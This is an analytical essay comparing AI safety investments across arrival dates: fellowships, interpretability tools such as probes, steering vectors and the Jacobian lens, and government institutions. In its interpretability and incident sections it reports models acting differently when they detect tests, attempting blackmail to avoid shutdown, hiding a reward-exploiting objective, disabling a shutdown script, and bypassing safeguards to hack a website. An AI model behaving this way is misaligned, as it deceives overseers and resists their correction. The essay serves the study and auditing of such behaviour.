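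Costs are equally uncertain. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. At placement rates of 61–80%, these come to about $34,000–$44,000 per person placed, before housing, meals, travel and staff. If only a quarter of the people placed would otherwise have stayed out of the field, each extra person costs at least about $135,000–$177,000. BlueDot has raised $35 million, so if it had spent everything and brought 100 extra people into the field, each would have cost $350,000.

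### The size of the field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The comparable count for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of 40% a year. McAleese's fitted curves give lower annual rates, about 21% for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff.

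Both methods are biased. The 2022 count missed organisations that McAleese later found, which makes growth since then look faster than it was. The curves treat every organisation as having always been its present size, so they show Google DeepMind with 30 safety staff from 2010 onwards, which makes growth look slower. The true growth rate is probably between the two estimates. A commenter suggested that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, in which case the safety field may not be catching up.

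The newest estimate is higher, at "something like two to three thousand" people working full time on making AI go well. Dewi Erwan, who built BlueDot Impact, gave it in an October 2026 interview from the organisation. At 25% growth, McAleese's 1,100 would have become only about 1,400 in a year. But another commenter on the 2025 analysis noticed that each revision raised the earlier counts, and inferred that the true number was probably 50–100% higher than the latest count. Applying that correction to the 1,400 gives 2,100–2,800, which is within Erwan's range.

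If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni work in a field of 2,000–3,000 people, between a third and a half of the field has taken a BlueDot course, unless the counts use different definitions. A course this common is probably a normal step for people already entering the field. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run it, made a similar point in 2024 when he said that people sign up because the topic already interests them. So even the assumed 10% effect could be too high.

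### One cohort in the three cases

Suppose a fellowship takes in 120 people, about as many as a MATS cohort, in January 2027. It ends in late March. By the end of August, five months later, 61% of them have full-time safety jobs, which is 73 people. They then leave the field at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The placement rate is measured, though for a selected group, while the attrition rate is an assumption. If transformative AI arrives T years after August 2027, the cohort has delivered

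73 × (1 − e^(−0.1 × T)) / 0.1

researcher-years. T is four months in the early case, and about 8.3 and 18.3 years in the other two.

What the fellowship added depends on what these people would have done without it. The table gives the extra researcher-years under three assumptions.

| Without the fellowship | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 73 would ever have joined | 24 | 413 | 613 |
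| A quarter would never have joined, and the rest would have joined six months later | 24 | 115 | 158 |
| All would have joined six months later | 24 | 16 | 6 |

The early figure is the same in every row because someone who would otherwise have started in February 2028 would have missed a 2027 arrival. In the late case, a six-month head start adds little because people who start earlier in this model also tend to leave earlier. Arguments about these programmes mostly concern whether participants would have entered the field anyway, which matters a great deal if AI arrives late but hardly at all if it arrives early. If AI arrives in 2027, helping people start sooner, as MATS aims to do, is as valuable as recruiting people who would never have entered the field.

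The attrition rate matters only for the late figures. A rate of 5% instead of 10% would raise the top row's late figure to 876, and a rate of 20% would lower it to 356. The early figure would stay at 24 either way.

Two to three thousand people will each do about one person-year of safety work in 2027, so the cohort's jobs would add only about 1% to the total. The fellows would also do about 28 person-years of research during the twelve weeks, more than they would do in their jobs by December. A fellowship in which people learn by doing real research is therefore worth more in the early case than a course of the same length.

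If the same cohort started in June 2027, its members would have their jobs by the end of January 2028, and in the early case they would contribute only the research they did during the programme. Funding a new fellowship now would therefore help mostly in the middle and late cases.

Counting researcher-years also gives everyone's time equal weight. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* instead weights each year by the researcher's seniority and ability and by the relevance of the work. New recruits would have little seniority at first, so this weighting would reduce the early figure most.

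### Too few mentors and jobs

Training takes time from people who could be doing research. Suppose that about 100 mentors each spend a tenth of their time on the programme for twelve weeks, and that each new employee then takes a tenth of a senior colleague's time. By the end of 2027, the cohort has used about 4.7 years of senior work and produced 52 years of work by fellows and new staff. If a senior year is worth eleven junior ones, the programme has produced no net gain by then. That ratio is high but possible for the best mentors, who are scarce. The problem shrinks in the later cases because recruits need less supervision and some become mentors.

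The supply of applicants doesn't limit the fellowships. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 804 reached the stage where mentors choose. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers.

The number of jobs is a tighter limit. Thomas-Walters cites a review of hiring needs by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about as many as work in the whole field. If the field grows by 25% a year, it will add perhaps 500–750 jobs. Some people do several fellowships and others return to their degrees, but these programmes clearly can't all match MATS's placement rate unless the field grows much faster.

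Thomas-Walters argues that a placement enlarges the field only if the person wouldn't have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The second condition is harder to test because it means asking employers. The 2025 alumni survey gives some grounds for concern. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents credited better research skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. CVs and references help people win jobs, but they don't enlarge the field if an equally good candidate would otherwise have been hired. The fellowship's screening of candidates may still save employers time.

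80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate for a safety job is often much better than the runner-up. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but few have what employers want. The field is particularly short of people who can run things. IAPS, for example, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. About 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in all other kinds of work.

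More money could also create more jobs. One commenter on Bergal's post expects people who have become rich through Anthropic to donate large sums, leaving a shortage of people and projects to fund. Training takes time, so this is a reason to start before the money arrives. It is also a reason to favour experienced managers and founders over junior researchers, who need someone else to create their jobs.

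Experienced people are also the best recruits whether transformative AI arrives soon or late. A good operations manager or policy specialist can be useful within months, and can take on junior staff if AI takes longer to arrive. But experienced people are harder to recruit. Leong noted that outreach had focused on younger people because they have more time and are more open to new ideas.

### Recruits who make AI more capable

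Some people who learn about AI safety go on to make AI more powerful. In its 2024 analysis, MATS listed three alumni working on AI capabilities, and the survey put the share at 1.4%. Someone at MATS later wrote that long-run career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, a cohort with 73 people in safety would also have about nine in capabilities.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the sizes of the two fields. A commenter on Bergal's post imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. A programme that added 500 people to each field would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. On this reasoning, even a poor programme helps, because an extra person makes more difference in the smaller field. But if the extra capabilities researchers made transformative AI arrive sooner, that would matter more than the ratio, because it would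 cut short every other project that takes a long time to produce results.

One critic also wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if they count, field-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for these companies should also credit it for the wider concern about AI risk, without which the world would now face the same dangers less prepared. She added that AI now attracts so much money and talent that new recruits can speed it up much less than the early ones did. Her second point is persuasive for programmes starting today, though whether field-building has done more harm than good so far remains an open question.

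### Junior work that AI takes over

AI may also learn to do a recruit's job before the recruit does. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outperform top experts by 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems, and would already put less effort into attracting beginners. Others replied that recruits can use the same AI systems to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that most of the field's impact comes from work other than research, such as helping people understand the risks.

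If AI overtakes new researchers in 2028, transformative AI is probably close, and the cohort would have contributed little by then anyway. The objection is more damaging if AI takes over junior tasks years before it transforms the world. Mentors take on beginners partly because beginners help with the research, and mentors will have less reason to do so once AI can provide that help more cheaply. Fewer people would then gain the experience that senior work requires. The cohort's estimated totals of 413 and 613 researcher-years don't account for this possibility.

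The same commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. 80,000 Hours also expects social and entrepreneurial skills to be hard to automate. A programme that teaches people to manage teams, advise officials or start organisations is therefore a safer bet for 2035 and 2045 than one that teaches only how to run experiments.

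## Interpretability methods and tools

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It may keep its value whenever transformative AI arrives, because researchers can apply the same methods to successive generations of models, and some of those methods already help companies test models before release. It is unclear whether today's tools will find enough to matter by the end of 2027, and whether they will still work on the AI systems of 2045.

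### How the tools work

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token that could come next. Interpretability tools work on the intermediate vectors, called activations.

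A probe checks activations for one property that a researcher has chosen, such as harmful intent in a user's request. The researcher collects requests with and without harmful intent, records the activation x for each, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · x + b

is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Checking a new request then takes almost no computing. But a probe can find only what someone thought to look for, and a high score shows only that the information is present, since the model may not be using it.

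Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes real use, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first to get a steering vector. In this example, adding the vector to the activations during a run pushes the model towards its behaviour in tests, and subtracting it pushes the model towards its behaviour in real use.

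Both methods need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a small extra network that rewrites each activation x as a combination of "features", using only a few of the many available. If f is the list of feature strengths, none of them negative, and D is the matrix that turns them back into an activation, training minimises

‖x − D f‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

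The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then infer each feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most, often using an AI system to read them. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

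Circuit tracing shows how a model's features activate one another as it produces a particular answer. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which combines with a feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin. By April 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of these circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

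### What carries over to the next model

The parameters of a probe or an autoencoder fit only the model whose activations they were trained on, so researchers have to repeat some of the work for each new model.

| Tool | What researchers redo | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Record activations and refit the weights | Labelled examples |
| Steering vector | Run the prompts and subtract again | Contrasting prompts |
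| Sparse autoencoder | Train a new one and label its features | Code and labelling methods |
| Circuit tracing | Train new components and trace each behaviour again | Software |

Probes and steering vectors take little work to redo, but training a large autoencoder is expensive, so shared components matter to people outside the big companies. Google DeepMind has released trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone type in a sentence and see which features activate.

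Even a modest change in how people use a model can make its autoencoders less useful. The first Gemma Scope autoencoders for chat models were trained on ordinary text. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained them further on chat conversations, they became better at detecting harmful requests.

Findings about a particular model usually lose their value faster than the methods that produced them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that when researchers study a model very different from future systems, most of what they learn isn't directly useful, but the work shows which methods are worth using again. For example, a reliable way of tracing circuits could matter a lot for safety, even though the Dallas circuit itself probably matters very little.

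### Interpretability in release audits

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The score was misleading because, as Google DeepMind recounts, the model had become much better at distinguishing tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaved best in what it classed as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than anything they got from sparse autoencoders.

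Anthropic considered the discovery and still released the model. Relying on the 0% would have misled the company about its own product, but interpretability corrected the error in time. The same team also worked on the audit of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months later.

In another test of these methods, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to believe that the automated graders used in its training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Teams that hadn't been told about this behavior then tried to discover it. Several succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability productively. According to Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, methods that don't look inside the model also succeeded, such as prompting it to speak as someone other than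 an AI assistant. The exercise therefore shows that interpretability can help auditors find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show that they need it.

*Putting up Bumpers* makes the main argument that interpretability is valuable even if transformative AI arrives soon. It assumes that AI able to automate much of AI research may be only a couple of years away, and that nobody will understand alignment well by then. It proposes that developers build about six imperfect checks, including interpretability audits. When a check finds a problem, developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Interpretability can also help find the cause by identifying the training data most responsible for the behaviour.

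On this view, interpretability has to catch only some of what the other checks miss, which is a much easier standard to meet than full understanding. Suppose five behavioural tests would each miss 40% of dangerous models. If the misses were independent, about 1% of dangerous models would pass all five. But if every miss had the same cause, such as evaluation awareness, 40% would pass all five, and a sixth behavioural test with the same weakness wouldn't help. An interpretability check that caught half of the models that got through would cut the figure to 20%. These numbers are made up, but in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, one cause did undermine a whole set of tests.

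Retraining a model until the checks find no problems weakens the checks, because each round favours models that they fail to catch. Anthropic has proposed a set of checks and thinks a developer with excellent versions of all of them might retrain thousands of times without weakening them much, while a developer with only two or three might fail after a handful of rounds.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for reading activations as words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in each input of a calculation would change each output. Here the input is the activation h at some layer, and the outputs are the final-layer vectors at the same token and all later ones.

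The researchers average these matrices over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because a matrix from one prompt would mix up the general meaning of an activation with its particular use in that prompt.

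The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern to get its answer.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised systems at once. The patterns found by the lens have a similar role. According to the paper, they cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. An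 auditor looking for complex plans could therefore start with these patterns.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ran six versions of the scenario thirty times each, with and without removing the patterns for about thirty words and word fragments like these last two.

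| | Normal model | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

This is close to the 8% from the earlier steering experiment, which is some reason to believe both figures, though they may come from different sets of tests. Either intervention may have removed more than evaluation awareness. Patterns for words like "fake" and "experiment" may also be involved in ordinary reasoning about honesty, and damaging that reasoning could itself cause blackmail. The model still declined in the large majority of runs, often explaining that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation.

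The lens also worked on the model with the hidden objective. The researchers applied it at the start of answers to ordinary requests, such as a multiplication problem, and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. Both words appeared consistently across all kinds of request, but never in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older method that skips the Jacobian, found neither word. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned, the lens showed words like "fraud" and "secretly" before the model wrote ordinary code. Safety training had weakened the signal but not removed it.

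An auditor with access to the model could run the lens on every transcript and send the suspicious ones to a person. Reading a layer takes one matrix multiplication, and the matrices need calculating only once per model. But in these tests, the researchers knew which objective to expect and chose the words accordingly. A real auditor would see "reward" listed with "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and might overlook it. Comparing the lists with those from an earlier model would help if the earlier model didn't have the same fault.

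The lens might miss some misbehaviour. When the model was asked to continue a passage in Spanish, it did so even after the researchers swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French", because it had practised this skill so much that it no longer depended on those patterns. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them too. The lens also works poorly for concepts that need more than one token, and some of its lists make no sense to readers. The researchers think the lens is useful for monitoring but don't claim that it is enough.

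### From first paper to first audit

How soon a new method could matter depends on the time between its first paper and its first use in a release decision. Very few methods have been used in such a decision, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit is the clearest example.

| Method | First paper | First known use before a release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors for language models | August 2023 | September 2025 | About 25 months |
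| Sparse autoencoders for language models | September 2023 | September 2025 | About 24 months |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | None confirmed | At least 5 months |

The first two dates are for the papers that popularized the methods, but related ideas existed earlier, so both lags could be longer. The Jacobian lens's lag is uncertain because the published examples include episodes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If the researchers used the lens during the audit, its lag was negative, which can happen when a company's own staff invent a method. If they applied it to the transcripts afterwards, it hasn't informed a release yet.

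Both lags ended in the same audit, so they amount to little more than one data point. They also come from successful methods, and most methods never reach an audit. Two years is therefore probably optimistic for a typical new method, though more help from AI could shorten the lag. At that pace, a method first published today would be ready in December 2028, a year too late for the early case.

Applying an existing method to a new problem can be much faster. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real use. Google DeepMind tries to find out within two weeks whether a new research direction is working, and recommends dropping it if there are no early signs that it is. Such work fits easily within thirteen months, so the early value of interpretability comes mostly from people who use existing tools on the newest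 models. They generally need access to those models, so in 2027 most of them will have to work at the companies that build the models or have those companies' cooperation.

### Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers put a lot of their effort into sparse autoencoders in 2024. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test of whether this work had produced anything useful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The main test used 3,850 different examples, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) that were absent from the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in that data, so it should have performed better on the new examples.

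An ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

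*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, came to a similar conclusion. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods were also about as good at spotting faults in datasets, a use for which autoencoders had looked promising.

The main advantage of autoencoders is finding things that nobody has named, so detecting an already named property is probably their least favourable test. Google DeepMind still considers them powerful for discovery, such as extracting a hidden goal. But it moved most of its effort elsewhere, and wrote that its progress in 2024 would have been much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks. The team also dropped its main aim of fully reverse-engineering models, and now picks a problem that matters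 for safety and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains this approach, using the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an example.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, rather than study its activations. DeepMind's researchers did this after Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. They concluded that its instruction to finish the task conflicted with its instruction to allow shutdown. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

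Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, ranked interpretability similarly in a plan for the case where AI can replace top AI researchers by 2027. He put fundamental interpretability research in the plan's second layer, for work that is important but less urgent, because he considered it too risky to work out the fundamentals first with so little time. But his first layer, for essential work, includes simple probes that monitor a model constantly, since a company could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost. Smith and colleagues' results support including probes there. The case against interpretability in short timelines therefore applies mainly to its more ambitious parts and much less to its cheapest tools.

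### If arrival comes later

Auditors can rely on a model's chain of thought only while it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model, had become less informative. If that continues, auditors will lose their simplest method and have fewer alternatives to tools that read activations. The Jacobian lens, one such tool, already detects reasoning steps that a model never writes down.

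Reasoning models are also harder to interpret. Circuit tracing works backwards from an output by calculating how much each internal step contributed. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens and chooses each one partly at random, so there is no smooth path from the final answer back to the start. Google DeepMind says that standard techniques often break here, and sees this as a reason to work on reasoning models now. It is also unclear how well the lens will scale. Gurnee and colleagues studied mostly large commercial models and left open how the patterns they found vary with model size.

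A new architecture could make these tools even less useful. Today's language models are transformers, and the tools depend on that to different degrees. Circuit tracing relies on a detail of how transformers move information between tokens. The lens needs layers to compare and a vocabulary to translate into, so it might be of little use on a system that doesn't work in words. Probes can be used on almost any neural network, because they need only its activations and labelled examples.

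The field has already been through one such change. Until about 2020, researchers mostly studied image models, where they could identify single neurons that detected wheels or cars. When Anthropic's founders turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons like these, but most responded to several unrelated concepts. The field took about two years to address this problem with sparse autoencoders. Researchers kept their aim and skills but had to replace their main method.

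If a change that large has a 10% chance of happening each year, and rebuilding the tools takes two years, today's tools have a 39% chance of still working at the end of 2035 and a 14% chance at the end of 2045. If transformative AI arrives at either date, the chance that a change in the previous two years has left auditors without working tools is only 19%. An active field of researchers is therefore much more likely to stay useful than any particular tool. The 19% may be too low, though, because a new architecture could itself make AI transformative, in which case the tools would stop working just as transformative AI arrived.

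Published methods are also more likely than private ones to remain useful if another developer takes the lead. If China or a different American company is ahead in 2045, knowledge held inside Anthropic may be of little use, but anyone can run a public tool on any model whose activations they can read. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration for open models. An article on Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This is only a first step, because auditing a new frontier model is much harder.

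Better tools may not be enough for much more capable AI. Anthropic expects its approach to start failing once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because such models might evade the checks in ways no human tester would have tried. By then, AI systems at about human level might be doing much of the safety research, but the tools would still have to improve as models do.

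### Amodei's target for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would "bet strongly" that between 2030 and 2035 interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much like an MRI scan. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates this diagnostic tool might arrive several years after the AI it is needed for.

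"By 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is less than a month away, or its end. The essay also doesn't define "most" or list the problems, so it is hard to say what would count as success. A fair test might plant several dozen different faults in models and count how many auditors find using only interpretability, without knowing what to look for. The closest published evidence is much weaker than that. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on two models and it picked up signs of the planted fault in both, but they knew what the faults were.

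In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a more modest, realistic goal, and useful alongside other methods. Even that is probably some way off, because the lens produces unreadable lists at some points and nobody knows how much it misses.

Anthropic will therefore probably miss the target, even on the later reading. But Amodei also argued that partial progress is useful, because each advance makes problems a little easier to find. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports his argument, since one pair of prompts and a simple subtraction were enough to show that a safety score of 0% was wrong.

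## Public institutions able to handle AI

An audit that uncovers a dangerous fault in an AI system helps only if someone acts on it. The company that built the system can fix the fault, but only a government can order a rival company to fix the same fault or take public services offline while they are at risk. Institutional capacity is the staff, expertise, legal powers and routines that let public bodies understand and respond to AI. It may keep its value whenever transformative AI arrives, because officials who can handle one generation of AI can probably learn to handle the next. Some of this capacity already exists, and that matters a lot if transformative AI arrives on the early date, thirteen months away. Over nineteen years, the bigger worry is that governments will lose the capacity they have built.

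### From an incident to a decision

In September 2026, news emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. To respond well to such an incident, officials must hear about it, understand it, have the power to act, and act in time.

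When the law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, officials don't have to rely on journalists or a company's goodwill to hear about them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them, according to CIO Dive.

Expert staff can judge how serious a problem is. In July 2025, a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, it combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the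 computers that the agent was using. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day. A team that knew only about conventional security, or only about AI, might have stopped after concluding that the flaws couldn't be exploited.

Access to models lets staff at public institutions check what companies tell them. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. OpenAI says this access helped AISI find faults that would have been much harder to find from outside.

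Legal powers matter when a company refuses to cooperate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

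Emergency routines set out in advance who calls whom and who decides. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. In such an emergency, an official would lose hours if they first had to find out who may take a tax website offline. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, describes several AISI exercises that year with national security partners and other departments, meant to help them coordinate faster in a crisis.

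To respond well to a danger from AI, a government must hear about it, understand it, have the power to act and act in time. A government that lacks one of these may get little from the others, so the most useful investment is often in whatever it does worst. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a government has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the four, independently. It then has a 41% chance of responding well. If it has no legal power and must ask the company to cooperate, which works 30% of the time, its chance falls to 15%. Hiring better experts, who understand the danger 90% of the time, would raise this only to 17%, while gaining the legal power would restore the 41%.

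### No-regret measures

A no-regret measure is a policy worth having however AI develops. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that nobody can calculate the risk from AI because there are no similar past events or precise models to work from. They want policymakers to prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

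Their approach is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort the measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building the means to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation, AI literacy |
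| Defences that help in any future | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI |
| Measures suited to normal technology | Open model releases and other competition, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one |

Narayanan and Kapoor call all of these no-regret except the measures suited to normal technology, which would help if AI develops like earlier technologies. Outside researchers can study an open model, and a fault in one company's model does less damage if much of the economy runs on others. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that define it) are public, and a developer that can choose between regulators might choose the laxest. They recommend pursuing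 these measures cautiously for now and getting better at changing course, which is easier with regulators, since a government can merge them, than with models that are already public.

The line between no-regret measures and others isn't always clear. Incentives for defenders to adopt AI count as no-regret, while making AI widely available for defence doesn't, but the two might look the same to a hospital's IT department.

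A no-regret measure isn't necessarily robust, because it may take effect too late. AI literacy would be useful in any future, but lessons that start in 2027 will do almost nothing to prepare people for transformative AI that arrives that December. Of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor call no-regret, transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and expert hiring are probably the most likely to help by then, and only where the law or the budget already exists. Calling a measure no-regret also leaves out what else the money could buy, whereas minimax regret is a decision rule that compares each option with the best alternative.

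### What people with opposed forecasts both support

Narayanan and Kapoor's list is more useful because people who don't expect slow change also agree with it. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors disagree with them about most things. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without aligning it.

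Yet when a few people from the two camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, they were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted an essay with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists measures that all six support:

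- research on aligning AI, including interpretability
- methods of controlling AI that work even if alignment fails
- keeping today's AI from running critical systems on its own, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions
- rules that make developers disclose their safety measures, and regular independent audits during and after training
- stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for independent safety researchers
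- technical experts in government who can track AI's progress and evaluate models
- the spread of useful AI through the economy, though not as fast as possible
- government vigilance for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI improves itself rapidly without outsiders knowing.

The forecasts in the same essay are already out of date. All six thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do but faster and cheaper, probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts much earlier. None of the measures on the list depended on the old dates, so the change is no reason to drop any of them, though it does make the slower ones less useful.

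Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the essay that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. By their own account, then, open releases and competing regulators are probably a good choice only if such AI arrives after about 2035, so they aren't no-regret measures.

The six authors are a small group, and none of them opposes AI regulation in general or wants to halt development. Their list omits any power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most such powers. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call government action more extraordinary the more it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think limits on who can have powerful AI would gain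 a few months at most, because rivals catch up quickly, and that governments would then demand ever stricter limits. They would rather fund defences for hospitals, schools and power grids.

This omission is most serious if transformative AI arrives early. If auditors concluded in autumn 2027 that a company was losing control of its newest system, the government would learn of the danger under the agreed measures but gain no way to intervene. Better-defended hospitals would help against criminals who misuse AI, but probably much less against an AI that could take over.

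Agreement hasn't produced much action, either. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the later essay, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits or protection for researchers. They blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. Resilience requires laws and money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can issue an emergency order alone.

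### When the laws take effect

The EU and two American states have gone further than the federal government, and several of their rules will have been in force for at least a year by the end of 2027.

| Rules | Start | Time in force by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 29 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 24 months |
| EU powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 17 months |
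| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 12 months |
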